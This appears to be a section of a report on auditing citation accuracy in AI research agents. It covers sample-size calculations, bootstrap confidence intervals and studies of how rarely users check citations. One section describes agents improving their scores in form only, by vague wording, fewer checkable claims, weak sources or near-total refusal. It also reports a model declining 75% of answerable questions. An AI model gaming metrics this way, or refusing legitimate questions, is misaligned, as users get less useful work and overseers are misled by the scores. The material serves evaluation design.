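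The example also shows why the rules need testing together. If the threshold alone had removed claims from the original draft at the same rates, it would have left about 48 supported and 15 unsupported claims, lowering the unsupported share by six points, from 30% to 24%. When applied after the support check, it lowers the share by only two points.

Searching again for these 23 claims, or marking them as uncertain, would each be another version for the audit to test.

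### How many claims to check

Suppose a designer hopes that the rules will cut unsupported claims from 10% to 5%. The usual formula for the number of claims to check in each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.10 and 0.05, n is about 430. Smaller differences need far more claims. Confirming the threshold's effect in the example, a drop from 8.7% to 6.5%, would take about 2,300 claims per version.

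These figures assume independent claims, but errors in the same report tend to cluster. If the auditor checks *m* claims per report and their errors have correlation ρ, the required number of claims grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten claims per report and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each version needs about 820 claims from 82 reports. Checking two claims per report would reduce this to about 470 claims, but the agent would have to write about 240 reports. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a small pilot can provide a better estimate.

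At ten minutes per claim, checking 820 claims for each of five versions would take nearly 700 hours, and few organizations will pay for that. A cheaper plan is to check all 820 claims only for the version with no rules and the version with all the rules, which would take about 270 hours, and to treat the results for single rules as rough guides.

Using the same questions for every version also helps, because the auditor can compare versions question by question. Fischer and colleagues calculate uncertainty by resampling questions. For an audit of reports, a program would draw questions at random with replacement, take all the checked claims from each, and recalculate the difference between two versions. After a thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences gives the 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual claims instead would make the interval too narrow.

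Tests of abstention also need a reasonable number of questions. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) gives its system a perfect abstention score because the system declined all 12 unanswerable questions. With so few questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

Fischer and colleagues tested three models on 100 references to nonexistent papers, and no model responded by citing a paper from the local collection. This supports a rate of such citations below 3% for each model. However, their score counts only identifiers of real papers in the collection, so it would miss an identifier invented for a nonexistent paper.

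### Meeting the rules in form only

An agent's scores can improve without the agent becoming more useful, even without deliberate cheating by the model. For example, a designer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that produces the fewest unsupported claims may have picked the one that produces the vaguest reports.

| What the agent does | Score that improves | Measure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
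| Makes fewer checkable claims | Share of claims unsupported | Share of the experts' listed facts that the report states |
| Uses vague wording | Shares unsupported and false | Share of those facts stated precisely enough to answer the question |
| Cites weak pages that repeat the claim | Citation recall and precision | False claims according to independent sources, with a rating of source quality |
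| Refuses nearly everything | Selective risk, and success on unanswerable questions | Coverage on answerable questions |

Ordinary coverage misses claims that the agent never drafts, because they don't count as declined. The experts' list catches these omissions because it exists before the agent writes anything. It also catches vague wording. For example, "Fabricated references have become considerably more common" is true and easy to support, but it doesn't give the number of affected papers to a user who asked for it.

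Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, offer a possible way to rate weak pages. They scored 1,517 references from nine chatbots on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, with up to 4 points for each. In July 2025, ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20 and those of Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS averaged 11.65.

Their method gives a nonexistent reference the lowest mark for relevance and accuracy but rates the other criteria from the details the chatbot supplied. An invented paper with a recent date and a respected journal's name could therefore score 14, above Hunyuan's average. An auditor should rate only references that have passed the existence check.

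In Fischer and colleagues' test, simple retrieval on Qwen3.6, an older model, declined 75% of the questions, although the collection held a source for all of them. Half of its answers were wrong, so the refusals did very little for accuracy. *FactReview* (2026), which checks the claims in papers under review, had the opposite problem when its check of experimental design was removed. Coverage rose to 80.2%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but false support also rose from 6.8% to 12.7%.

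### Whether readers check

Some unsupported claims will survive any set of rules, though readers might catch them by opening the links. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers over Zoom as they used chatbots for their own work. Each worked for half an hour while thinking aloud, without knowing that the study was about checking.

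Even these readers checked selectively. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own writing. Six noticed an error and accepted it without looking further, in one case because the difference between two versions of a model didn't matter for the task. Another participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, found one quotation in its source and then skipped checking the next two.

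Participants often checked an answer when it conflicted with what they already knew, so a plausible false claim on an unfamiliar subject is likely to go unchecked. Checking was also hard work, and some participants couldn't find a claim in the source because they searched for the chatbot's wording, which was a paraphrase. Showing the copied passage beside each citation would remove that obstacle.

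Experiments with ordinary users found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people question a chatbot that supplied zero, one or five citations. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. The experiment detected checks by tracking mouse activity, so the figure may include people who only hovered over a citation number to see the address.

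In Ouyang and Narechania's study, 12 students had to judge whether chatbot answers were accurate, but they hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system.

Citations also make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are bad. Ding and colleagues found that answers with random citations earned less trust than those with relevant ones but more than those with none. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US participants, Li and Aral (2025) found that invalid references raised trust as much as valid ones. A false claim may therefore do more harm with a bad citation than with none, so an audit should count the two cases separately.

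Hedges are harder to assess. Li and Aral colored parts of some answers to show the model's confidence. The coloring reduced people's trust, their clicks and the time they spent on the answer. One version marked only uncertain text, and the other marked both uncertain and confident text. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but they never tested high-confidence marks alone.

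In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found the opposite effect on checking. People opened the source 70% of the time when a chatbot began its answer with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% without the phrase. The study had only six participants and used quiz questions chosen so that they wouldn't know the answers, so Li and Aral's result deserves much more weight. The two studies also used different kinds of hedge. A sentence that admits doubt may prompt people to check the source, whereas colored text may just put them off.

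A designer who plans to mark uncertain claims can test the markings on the agent's own users. The designer gives each user a report with a few planted bad citations, with or without the markings, and counts how many the user finds before revealing them.
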